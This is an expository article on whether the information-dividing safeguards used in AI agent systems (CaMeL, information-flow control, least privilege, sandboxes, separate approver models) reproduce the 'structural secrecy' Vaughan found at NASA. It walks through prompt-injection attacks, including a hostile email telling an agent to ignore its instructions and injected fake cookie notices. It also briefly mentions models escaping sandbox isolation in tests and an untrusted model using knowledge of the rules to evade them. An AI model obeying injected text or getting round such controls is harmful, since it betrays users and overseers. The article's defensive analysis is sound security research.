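# Deliberate Compartmentalization of AI Systems by Safety and Security Designs

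## Divided knowledge among AI instances and the idea of structural secrecy

Compartmentalization is the deliberate division of information so that no single person or program holds all of it. Armies and intelligence agencies have long used it, and developers now do something similar with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do tasks over many steps, such as running code or sending email. One copy of a model may read incoming documents, another take actions, and a third check the work, each with only part of the information. This limits what an attacker can steal and what a misbehaving model can do. It may also create a problem familiar from human organizations, in which several offices each hold part of a warning and nobody with the power to act on it sees all of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's own structure keeps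 knowledge from the people who need it. Whether safeguards that divide knowledge also produce structural secrecy among AI agents is an open question.

### Copies of one model

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Each instance also has a context, which is the text and data it is processing during a task, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. The model uses the weights and the context to compute what to write next.

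Two instances of one model therefore have the same education and separate memories. If one has read a contract, the other has no trace of it until some person or program copies the contract, or a message about it, into the other's context. (To say that an instance "knows" something means only that the information is in its weights or its context, where it can affect the output.)

Suppose a firm uses three instances of the same model to pay its suppliers. The mail instance reads the firm's inbox, and on Monday it reads a note from a supplier whose office will be closed all week. The payments instance can move money but cannot open the inbox. On Wednesday it receives a request, apparently from the same supplier, to send the next payment to a new bank account. The checking instance compares each payment with a spending limit, and this one is under the limit. Neither an office closure nor a change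 of bank is unusual on its own, but together they suggest an impostor, since nobody at the supplier was at work to send the request. This sign of an impostor is a joint fact, meaning a fact that someone can see only by combining information from different places.

### Security rules that divide information

The firm in the example was following standard advice, most of which is much older than AI agents. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines compartmentalization as a nonhierarchical grouping of information that controls access more finely than classification levels alone. Because the grouping is nonhierarchical, two officers with the same clearance can belong to different compartments, much as two instances of the same model can have different contexts.

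Under the need-to-know rule, a person or AI instance receives only the information its task requires. NIST's *need-to-know* entry comes from the handling of US government secrets, where someone in the executive branch must determine that a prospective recipient needs specific classified information for a lawful government function.

Least privilege is the matching rule for permissions. Under NIST's *least privilege* entry, a system should restrict the access of users, or of processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum their tasks require. An AI agent is a process acting on someone's behalf, so the definition covers it. The two rules overlap because a rule about actions also divides knowledge. For example, a program without permission to open an inbox can't read the messages in it.

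Separation of duties splits a sensitive action so that no single party can complete it alone, as when one employee requests a payment and another approves it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes an untrusted program running with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. This isolation also leaves an agent with fewer ways to check things, since without the network it cannot look up whether a claim in its instructions is true.

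A newer group of safeguards treats the model itself as a possible threat. These safeguards, called control protocols, are rules for using an AI safely even if it might be working against its overseers. They commonly separate the AI doing a task (the worker) from its checker and withhold some details of the checking from the worker. In untrusted monitoring, the checker is itself an instance of a model that the developers do not fully trust, so they have another reason to limit what information passes between the two.

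### What Vaughan means by structural secrecy

Vaughan's main case was NASA, asking why nobody outside one engineering group stepped in during the years of known booster trouble before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines structural secrecy as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes the evidence, which is unusually deep for a study of a single organization: more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and Vaughan's own interviews.

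Her texts describe many obstacles to knowing, most of which involve specialization, layers of reporting, or rules about what counts as reportable.

Vaughan argues that as an organization grows, division of labor, hierarchy and physical distance separate people from knowledge of each other's tasks and goals. Technical language makes this worse, since the vocabulary of one task can hide its content from colleagues who work on another. She also draws on earlier research about organizations that broke the law without some participants knowing it. Each employee performed a legitimate act without seeing the others, and only the combined acts were a violation. This is the part of her account most similar to three AI instances that each complete an innocent-looking piece of a task.

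Each layer of an organization shortens the information it passes up. Before every launch, NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier, Vaughan reports, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data and ambiguity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, attributes such omissions to the need for brevity as all the parts of the system came together and the need for consensus at each level. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, adds a third reason. When reviewers found a technical problem, engineers fixed it before the file moved up. Each higher tier therefore received the original judgment with more supporting data, so the engineers' conscientious work made the conclusion look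 firmer than it was.

Rules about what counts as reportable filter information before anyone writes a report. NASA's external safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently. Vaughan found that a problem reached them only if NASA's engineers had already judged it serious, which was the judgment that most needed an outside check. Labels can have the same effect. After Challenger, NASA began to class anomalies as "in-family" if they fell within its engineers' past experience, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that familiar problems then got less attention by definition, and foam debris, which later led to the loss of Columbia, was one of them.

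More reporting would not necessarily solve this problem. Vaughan notes that rules guaranteeing wide distribution of information can give people so many documents that much of the material goes unread. NASA's reviewers had plenty of documents, but they coped with the volume by relying on oral briefings from the engineering groups whose work they were reviewing, so they could challenge only what those groups presented.

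Structural secrecy does not require anyone to hide anything. The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster had indicated that middle managers suppressed information. Vaughan reconstructed the decisions from the archive, rejected that reading, and attributed the failure to ordinary features of a large organization. Her 2005 chapter *System Effects* distinguishes individual secrecy, where people try to keep bad news from the top, from structural secrecy, where organization and dependence on others for information obscure how serious a problem is.

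Everyone at NASA knew about the booster damage and the foam, Vaughan writes, but the reasons for alarm were not passed on. Structural secrecy is therefore a wider idea than missing data, and anyone who applies it to AI has to watch for two forms. An instance may lack a fact altogether, or it may have the fact in its context but lack whatever would make it alarming. The payments instance was in the second position when it had the request for a new bank account.

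The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached conclusions very similar to Vaughan's, but its report should not count as independent support for the concept, because Vaughan joined the board's research staff and wrote a chapter of the report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006).

### How deliberate division could produce it

Deliberate compartmentalization differs from structural secrecy in that somebody decides on it, usually for good reasons, and can say what each party is not supposed to see. Structural secrecy is a by-product, and typically nobody has a list of what it hides.

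Even so, a deliberate division can produce structural secrecy, because the designer may intend the separate pieces but not their combinations. The firm in the example meant to keep its inbox away from the instance that moves money. It did not mean to hide an impostor, and probably never considered that the two decisions were connected. Vaughan places her work in a tradition that starts with the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1936 that purposeful social action inevitably has consequences nobody anticipated. A compartment can block exactly what its designer wanted to block and still become a source of structural secrecy, if it also keeps a warning from everyone who could have used it.

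An instance that withheld what it knew in order to mislead its overseers would be engaging in concealment, the AI counterpart of what Vaughan calls individual secrecy, rather than structural secrecy. Control protocols are meant to guard against such concealment. Evidence that models sometimes deceive people therefore does not show that compartments hide joint facts.

Vaughan, who uses analogy as a method, treats the extent to which two analogous things agree as an empirical question. This applies to the analogy between structural secrecy at NASA and divided knowledge among copies of a language model. The problem may be milder among AI instances in some respects and worse in others. Instances of one model share a vocabulary, so jargon should be a smaller barrier than it was between NASA's offices. A developer can also, in principle, record every context in full, whereas an employer cannot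 record everything its employees know. But people in separate departments meet at lunch and overhear things, while an instance receives only what a person or program places in its context. A complete record also helps only if a person or program reads across it, which NASA's reviewers failed to do despite having extensive documentation.

NASA's outside regulators were independent but were told too little, and AI checkers still seem likely to have the same problem. If developers separate a checker from the worker so that the worker cannot influence it, the checker may be free to object but lack the information that would give it a reason to.

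### The claim in four steps

The claim that AI safeguards recreate structural secrecy depends on several steps, all of which must be true. No study has traced all of them in a single AI system. The evidence comes from different systems and in some cases from human organizations, and evidence for one step does not support the next.

1. Safeguards withhold information from some instances, or from the people who oversee them. Design documents can test this, since developers describe in them what each instance receives and what it does not. They are good evidence of intention. Actual practice can differ, for instance when two supposedly separate instances can write to the same file.

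2. Some of the withheld information forms joint facts that matter for safety. Many compartments probably hide nothing of importance, so this needs showing case by case. Theory can establish when a combination contains something that the separate pieces, or summaries of them, do not. Accident inquiries can show that such facts existed in human organizations before a disaster (on the eve of the Challenger launch, as Vaughan tells it, people at each site on a conference call lacked something that people elsewhere knew). Only incident reports can show that they have arisen in AI systems in actual use.

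3. Neither the agents nor their overseers recover those facts. Agents can ask each other questions, and a human supervisor may notice a mismatch, so a divided fact is not necessarily a lost one. Controlled experiments are the best test, because the researcher deals out the pieces and knows the right answer. The classic design is the hidden profile, in which the facts a group shares favor a wrong answer and the facts that single members hold, once combined, reveal the right one. Trials of remedies help as well. If a cheap change in what agents report brings the joint fact back, the secrecy is real but easy to repair.

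4. Harm follows. Incident reports are the main evidence for AI systems, and accident inquiries for human institutions. Investigators have to establish that somebody would have acted differently with the whole picture, and that acting differently would have helped, which is hard to do after the event. The record is also lopsided. A failure leads to an investigation, while an attack that came to nothing because an instance lacked the relevant password may leave no trace, so a count of incidents will tend to understate what the compartments prevented.

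## Design documents: what current safeguards keep from each AI instance

Developers describe in some detail how they divide work among AI instances, and their descriptions largely settle the first step of the claim. Safeguards do withhold information from some instances, usually on purpose, and the documents often show which instances lack which information. Developers write much less about what an instance might have noticed if it had seen more of that information.

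### Prompt injection and insider risk

Most of these designs respond to prompt injection, an attack in which someone gets a language model to follow instructions that its user never gave. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The attack is possible because a model receives its user's request and everything it reads as one string of text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. The agent can already read and send mail, so the attack succeeds if the model follows the instructions in that email.

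Developers can train models to resist such lines or filter them out, and both help. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports that attack success rates keep falling but have not reached zero. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites research in which Milad Nasr and others got past one combination of these defenses every time and a dozen others about as easily. Many engineers therefore assume that some instance will follow a hidden instruction, and they arrange the system so that this instance can't do much.

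Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a broader reason in an essay of October 10, 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". Engineers can usually trace the behavior of ordinary software to particular code, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them act on it. Nadella compares such a model to an employee with wide access. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his central point, that a model need not be malicious to be a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He therefore argues that a company should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and keep authority over its actions. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider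 risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it.

This is a good argument for limiting what models can do, but a weaker one for limiting what they know. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles from the essay, and only the one on independent controls deals directly with what a model may read. Others call for a readable record of every meaningful action and for prompt disclosure of failures, which would spread information more widely.

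### Limits on action, access and awareness

A safeguard can limit an instance's actions, access, or awareness. A limit on action prevents the instance from doing something, such as sending money. A limit on access prevents it from reading something. A limit on awareness leaves it unaware of something about its situation, such as the rules that other software will apply to its requests, the purpose of its output, or the circumstances in which someone produced a figure it has.

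Only limits on access and awareness keep information from an AI instance. An instance that can't send money, for example, may still read every email and object to a payment.

The firm from the earlier example later rebuilds its payment system as a team of agents. It then receives an email about an unpaid invoice for 18,400 euros. The email gives new bank details, asks the firm not to phone because the supplier is replacing its switchboard, and ends with a nickname that the supplier's bookkeeper has never used. One instance, the reader, processes the email and must fill in four fields: supplier, invoice number, amount and account number. It copies all four correctly. Another instance, the payer, receives only those fields from the reader and sends the money.

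Both instances did what the firm built them to do. The instance that read the email saw that it was odd but did not know that a payment depended on it. The instance handling the payment could see that the account number was new, which happens often enough for honest reasons, but could not learn that the email was odd. Neither had enough information to know that a large payment was about to go to an account whose only source was a suspicious message.

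Five common designs could each contribute to this outcome, though not equally.

| Design | Limit on action | Limit on access | Limit on awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined reader and privileged actor | The reader has no tools | The actor never sees the original text | The reader may not know what its output is for |
| Information-flow control | Software blocks some requests | The planner sees a variable name in place of untrusted text | The planner may not know the rules |
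| Least-privilege identities and tools | Each agent has a short list of tools | Only where the firm also narrows reading rights | None necessarily |
| Separate sandboxes and memories | The sandbox restricts network use and holds no passwords | Each run lacks what other runs read | A run may not know that it is one of a series |
| Separate proposer and approver | The proposer cannot finish the action alone | The approver lacks the source material | The approver may not know why the action arose |

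### A reader without tools and an actor without the text

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the first design in 2023 as the "dual LLM" (large language model) pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design divides work between two models. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, so instructions hidden in that material cannot directly make it act.

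The best-known version is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before any instance has read anything untrusted. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Whenever a step requires reading, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer under a variable name, and the privileged model never sees the answer. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against the firm's policies before using a tool.

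*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a dual-LLM agent in which an injection cannot add actions to the plan. It can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan ensures that the email goes to the boss, but text planted in the calendar can still change its contents.

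The invoice falls into this gap, since a fraudster needs no hidden instruction, only a false account number in the proper field. CaMeL's tags could help, because they record that the number came from the inbox, and a policy could refuse payments to any account missing from the supplier file. But somebody has to write that policy in advance. The tag also records only where the number came from, so the strange request not to phone is lost.

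ConductorOne, which sells software for managing employees' access to systems, describes a commercial version in *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*. Its privileged agents approve and deny requests without seeing what users wrote. Its quarantined agents summarize the requests, usually by picking from a fixed list of options, and have "zero knowledge of what happens downstream". If an employee writes that a request is critical and demands immediate approval, the quarantined agent passes on that someone considers it urgent and discards the demand. This removes an injection, but unusual pressure is also a common sign of fraud, and it reaches the privileged agent only if the list has an option for it.

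Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this separation in teams where one agent assigns subtasks to others. They tested five models, with 949 attacks per model in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. None succeeded against a version modified for teams. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so on this test the separation had little left to prevent in the newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

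For the newer models, the drop in task success was larger than these gains. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without any attack, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the original results more favorably, saying that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable performance on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. AgentDojo is an easier test in this respect because its tasks need only about five tool calls each.

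Most of the failures arose because the privileged model fixed its plan before anyone had seen the data. Some closely resemble lost joint facts. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the exact machine or dates in the request, so it returned data for a nearby machine or period. The parent agent's program was already complete, so it could carry on with the wrong data even though the task's terms ruled that data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this unchecked scope substitution. They do not give a rate for it, and the consequence was a failed benchmark task rather than harm. But nobody was attacking the system in these runs, so the separation alone kept a visible mismatch from the one instance that could have changed the plan.

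The problem grows when an agent works through an ordinary screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CaMeL whose planner never sees the screen and must write down in advance what to do in every state it might be in. Each plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% counting the best of five attempts.

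Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own system with fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The instance that looked at the screen falsely reported a cookie notice, so the agent followed the plan's existing branch for dismissing cookie notices. It clicked through to the attackers' site, though the planner had never written an instruction to go there. Two cross-checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

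### Labels that decide where data may go

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and ordinary software uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data when it arrives, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before each use of a tool. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

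When an instance combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If R(x) is the set of people who may read document x, then a summary z of documents x and y has the readers R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y), the people on both lists. In Microsoft's example, an agent handles Alex's mail, including a message from Priya that contains unpublished sales figures and a question from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the software will not send it to Marco on its own. This prevents a leak that could happen without an attacker, if the agent included the figures in a helpful reply to Marco.

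Under the same rule, people may read a joint fact only if they may read every piece of information it depends on. If half the evidence of a fraud is in a file for the purchasing team and half is in a file for the legal team, and nobody belongs to both teams, then nobody may read the combined evidence. Microsoft's sample policy allows exceptions when the decision to send arose from trusted data alone or when a human agrees.

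For the invoice, labels do better than cleaned fields alone. The account number is labeled "untrusted", and a policy that permits payments only on trusted data would stop the transfer and ask an employee. But every outside email gets the same label, so an employee who has approved forty honest invoices sees a similar request for the forty-first. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see many such requests start approving them without much thought. Their system also lets a user endorse a whole email as trusted, so that one approval can replace ten. This is convenient for a to-do list but risky when the user has only skimmed the email.

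FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planning model open them. If the planner opens one to read an email, for example, the software marks the planner's whole context as untrusted and from then on restricts what it may do without a human's approval.

Costa and colleagues also define which tasks this impairs. A task is data-independent if some sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are, such as upvoting a particular post. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the right actions depend on what the list contains. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine is also data-dependent. Detecting an unexpected danger generally will be too, which suggests that hiding data does the most harm on tasks where a warning would matter.

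With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also tested it with the checks off and found that hiding untrusted text from the planner reduced usefulness by 6.3%. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler planner under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, because a planner that had not read untrusted text kept more of its permissions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, systems of this kind complete up to 30% fewer tasks than agents with no such controls.

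Kolluri and colleagues also noticed that the planners in FIDES and CaMeL were not told the rules that the surrounding software enforced, so they kept making plans that the software blocked. The team built Prudentia, which adds the rules to the tool descriptions and keeps the planner updated on its own label. With o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any human approval rose from 50.1% under FIDES to 59.1% under Prudentia. With o4-mini, the number of approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, but overall completion also fell, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

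The enforcement software was the same in both systems, so not giving the planner the rules had added no security in these tests. This was an oversight in the earlier designs and was easy to correct. The result holds for a planner that the developers trust, as Kolluri and colleagues assume. A model working against its overseers might use knowledge of the rules to get around them.

Hiding text can even help an agent do its job. On WASP, a test with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, injected text diverted unprotected agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks because its planner couldn't see the injected text and be confused by it. But the tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither required the planner to understand the text hidden from it.

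### Identities and tools with least privilege

Under least privilege, each agent gets its own identity with access to a short list of tools. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions recommends roles built around small tasks, separate roles for reading and writing, and extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes permissions. These restrictions are meant to limit the damage if an attacker fools an agent or the agent makes a mistake.

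Removing an agent's write permissions does not necessarily limit what it can learn. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help engineers during outages. It could read production logs, post in the chat program Slack and draft documents, but it could not edit or delete anything. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause in the logs before any human had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent that had access to the code for a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it reached production. This is a single account by a company of its own product, and no designer had planned the exchange, but it shows that agents can still combine information they hold separately when one of them is strictly limited in what it can do.

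Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and code may look harmless in each system but still be able to correlate data across all of them, and it recommends tools that examine permissions in combination. This is sensible advice against theft, but in the invoice case, an agent would catch the fraud by correlating the inbox with the supplier file. If a firm restricts read permissions as tightly as write permissions, it may leave no instance able to notice the fraud.

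Restrictions of this kind can also make a system much less useful while preventing few attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested a privilege-control tool called Progent and a simplified control in the style of CaMeL. Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models it was measured on. The CaMeL-style control reduced usefulness less but left the attack success rate about the same. Only a defense trained into the model measurably improved security. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations for agents that work through a command line. Its CaMeL-style control was a gate on commands rather than the full system, so the result is better evidence about badly fitting restrictions than about CaMeL.

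### Separate sandboxes and memories

Designers often recommend separate sandboxes and separate memories together. Their effects on knowledge are quite different.

A sandbox mainly limits what an agent can do. Clinton reports that remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, run in a temporary sandbox that holds no login credentials. When the agent uses an outside service, a separate program adds the credentials after the request leaves the sandbox. All traffic also passes through a checkpoint that permits only approved destinations, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction cannot send stolen data elsewhere. The withheld credentials contain no warning about a supplier, so the payer in the example could work under the same restrictions with the whole email in its context. The list of approved destinations does limit what an agent can look up, but a firm can add a company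 register or its own supplier records to it.

Separate memories keep each AI instance from learning what other instances have encountered. *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that each type of agent have its own runtime, database, memory and encryption keys, so that an attacker who corrupts one cannot spread to the rest. Many systems go further and start each run with an empty context. This keeps an instruction planted in a shared memory from influencing every later run, but it also hides patterns that span several runs. For example, a firm might receive three emails in the same month, each claiming that a different supplier has changed banks and asking the firm not to phone. If a separate run handles each email, each run has only one slightly odd message to go on and cannot detect the pattern.

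FINOS also recommends a matrix specifying which agents may communicate with each other, and a filter that passes only data of approved types and formats. The reader's four fields would pass such a filter, but a remark that the email seems wrong would be blocked unless someone had created a format for remarks.

The FINOS framework asks firms to log all communication between agents and to correlate security events across them. It suggests that additional agents may have to review the logs because of their volume. This might reveal the pattern across the three bank changes, but only if the system had recorded each odd email as an event and the review happened before the money left.

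### Separate proposer and approver

Developers now apply separation of duties to models too. In Google's agent for the Chrome browser, one model plans and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves the action if it serves the user's stated goal and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection the planner can try again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

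The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the web content that led to it, so a malicious page can't inject instructions into the critic directly. Google Cloud credits CaMeL as a partial inspiration. Google acknowledges that the critic has "less context" but argues that its job is also simpler. This argument is persuasive for crude attacks. If the user asked for a train ticket and the planner proposes to upload a password file, the critic can detect the mismatch without knowing what was on the page.

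The invoice case is harder. An approver of this type would learn that the user wants to pay the supplier, which matches the proposed payment of 18,400 euros. The signs that the account is wrong are in the email, but the designer withholds emails from the approver to protect it.

The approver could know more without breaking the separation. Ordinary software could record in the metadata that the account number had changed since the last payment and that the new number came from an outside email, without including any text the attacker wrote. What the approver can notice depends heavily on which fields the designer chose, and a designer who thinks only about injection will tend to choose few.

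Adding a second model does not solve this either. Nadella recommends that a different model or an independent mechanism help verify high-impact actions, so that one system's blind spots do not determine the outcome. This helps when the first model reasons badly, but two models that receive the same four fields still lack the same email. Nadella also sees a limit to having models test one another, and Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire* reports the worry that companies could end up with black boxes watching other black boxes. Control protocols separate a worker from its monitor in a similar way.

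### Intended barriers and actual ones

A design document can show that the designer meant to keep the email from the payer, but not that the payer never saw it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a barrier can fail even when each part works as designed. They built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never received that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into the request it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated anything from the coordinator as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. The fix was to give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions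 and one for data hidden from the receiving planner. It worked, but it lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average and gave the receiving planner less information than before.

Neglect can also weaken a barrier. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent broad read access because its first task seems harmless, add write access as the task grows, and rarely review the permissions. Microsoft's support for information-flow labels in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental, covers only some tools, and is off by default. Sandboxes can fail too. In 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during cybersecurity tests and reached the internet.

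In these cases, instances had more information or reach than the design allowed. It is just as possible for a system to hide more than a framework calls for. This would happen if a firm adopted FINOS's separate databases and message filters but put off the harder work of correlating events across agents.

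## Accident inquiries: when divided knowledge harmed human institutions

In the invoice example, the reader and the payer each held half of a warning. People in large organizations have often been in the same position. After a serious accident, investigators can question them and work out who knew what, but it is harder to tell whether combining that knowledge would have prevented the harm.

The US Army deliberately created the barrier to sharing knowledge at Oak Ridge, and US intelligence agencies did the same before September 2001. Nobody designed the barriers that mattered at NASA, and those at Chernobyl were partly deliberate.

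### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida the next morning, and forecasters expected the temperature there to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about -5°C) overnight. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters in Utah, had found soot behind the first O-ring after several flights. The worst case came from the coldest launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that colder rubber would seal too slowly.

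The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced what happened to this warning. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that they wait until the O-rings reached 53 degrees. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and muted its line for about half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then decided without them, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

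Because the line was muted, Vaughan writes, people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people at the other sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke, so no one on the call could tell how widespread the opposition was.

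The warning also did not reach higher-level managers. At about 11:30 p.m. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, and his boss telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. They told Aldrich that rough seas might delay the booster recovery ships but did not mention the argument with Thiokol. Mulloy later testified that the issue belonged to his level of management and had been resolved there, and that it broke no launch rule. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

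There was also evidence on the launch pad. In the morning, an ice inspection team pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and read about 25 degrees on the left one and about 8 degrees near the bottom of the right one. The joint that failed was in the lower part of the right booster. The team did not report the readings because it had no launch rule about surface temperatures. Even if the instrument read too low, the team had measured the booster temperatures that Thiokol's engineers had spent the previous evening trying to estimate from forecasts.

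The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees, and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said he was certain he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. But both men testified after seven people had died, when no official was likely to say he would have launched anyway.

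Lucas also testified that, on the morning of the launch, he had been told some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53 degrees. He therefore had much of the warning, but he considered the question closed because he had also seen a signed Thiokol document stating that the cold would not matter.

The technical case was also weak, partly because Thiokol's engineers had divided the work of making it. They split up the charts to be ready in time, and according to Vaughan, some wrote the final recommendation before seeing the data charts their colleagues were still preparing. Some of the data contradicted the 53-degree limit, and someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees. When Marshall's managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

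The pooled data would therefore have been ambiguous. The missing fact most likely to have stopped the launch was that Thiokol's engineers still disagreed with their managers. Thiokol gave only its conclusion in its final message and left out this dissent. Knowing about it could have mattered because Hardy had said that he would not overrule the contractor, and Lucas said that knowing the extent of the opposition would have changed his mind.

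### Damage that came to look normal

Vaughan argues that missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA had known about the O-ring damage for years. She asks how the people who knew about it came to think it was acceptable.

Her answer is the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly reclassify a departure from the design as acceptable until it no longer seems like one. The booster's design allowed no O-ring damage, but engineers found some in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They looked for the cause and believed they had fixed it, and the next flight showed no damage. When damage returned, they calculated a safety margin and found the seals could tolerate even more. That first acceptance became the precedent for later ones.

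In *Changing NASA* (2006), Vaughan explains why the warning signs did not alarm people at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the damage arose in circumstances so unusual that engineers didn't expect them again. Eventually damage became so frequent that it seemed to confirm the booster was behaving as predicted. Each decision was reasonable given the one before it, and nobody went back to the original standard.

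The Rogers Commission described a similar sequence more harshly, saying that managers at NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also found that NASA had minimized the problem in briefings. The Commission found no mention of the O-rings in the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight, which seems to conflict with Mulloy's testimony that he had told everyone about them.

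Aldrich's testimony to the Rogers Commission largely reconciles them. He went back through the old reviews and found one that gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. Later reviews noted only that erosion had occurred again and was not a concern. The booster project had also stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight never recorded it. In July 1985, after a particularly bad case, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Senior officials could therefore have heard about the erosion many times, always being told it was harmless, without seeing the evidence that might have led them to question that judgment.

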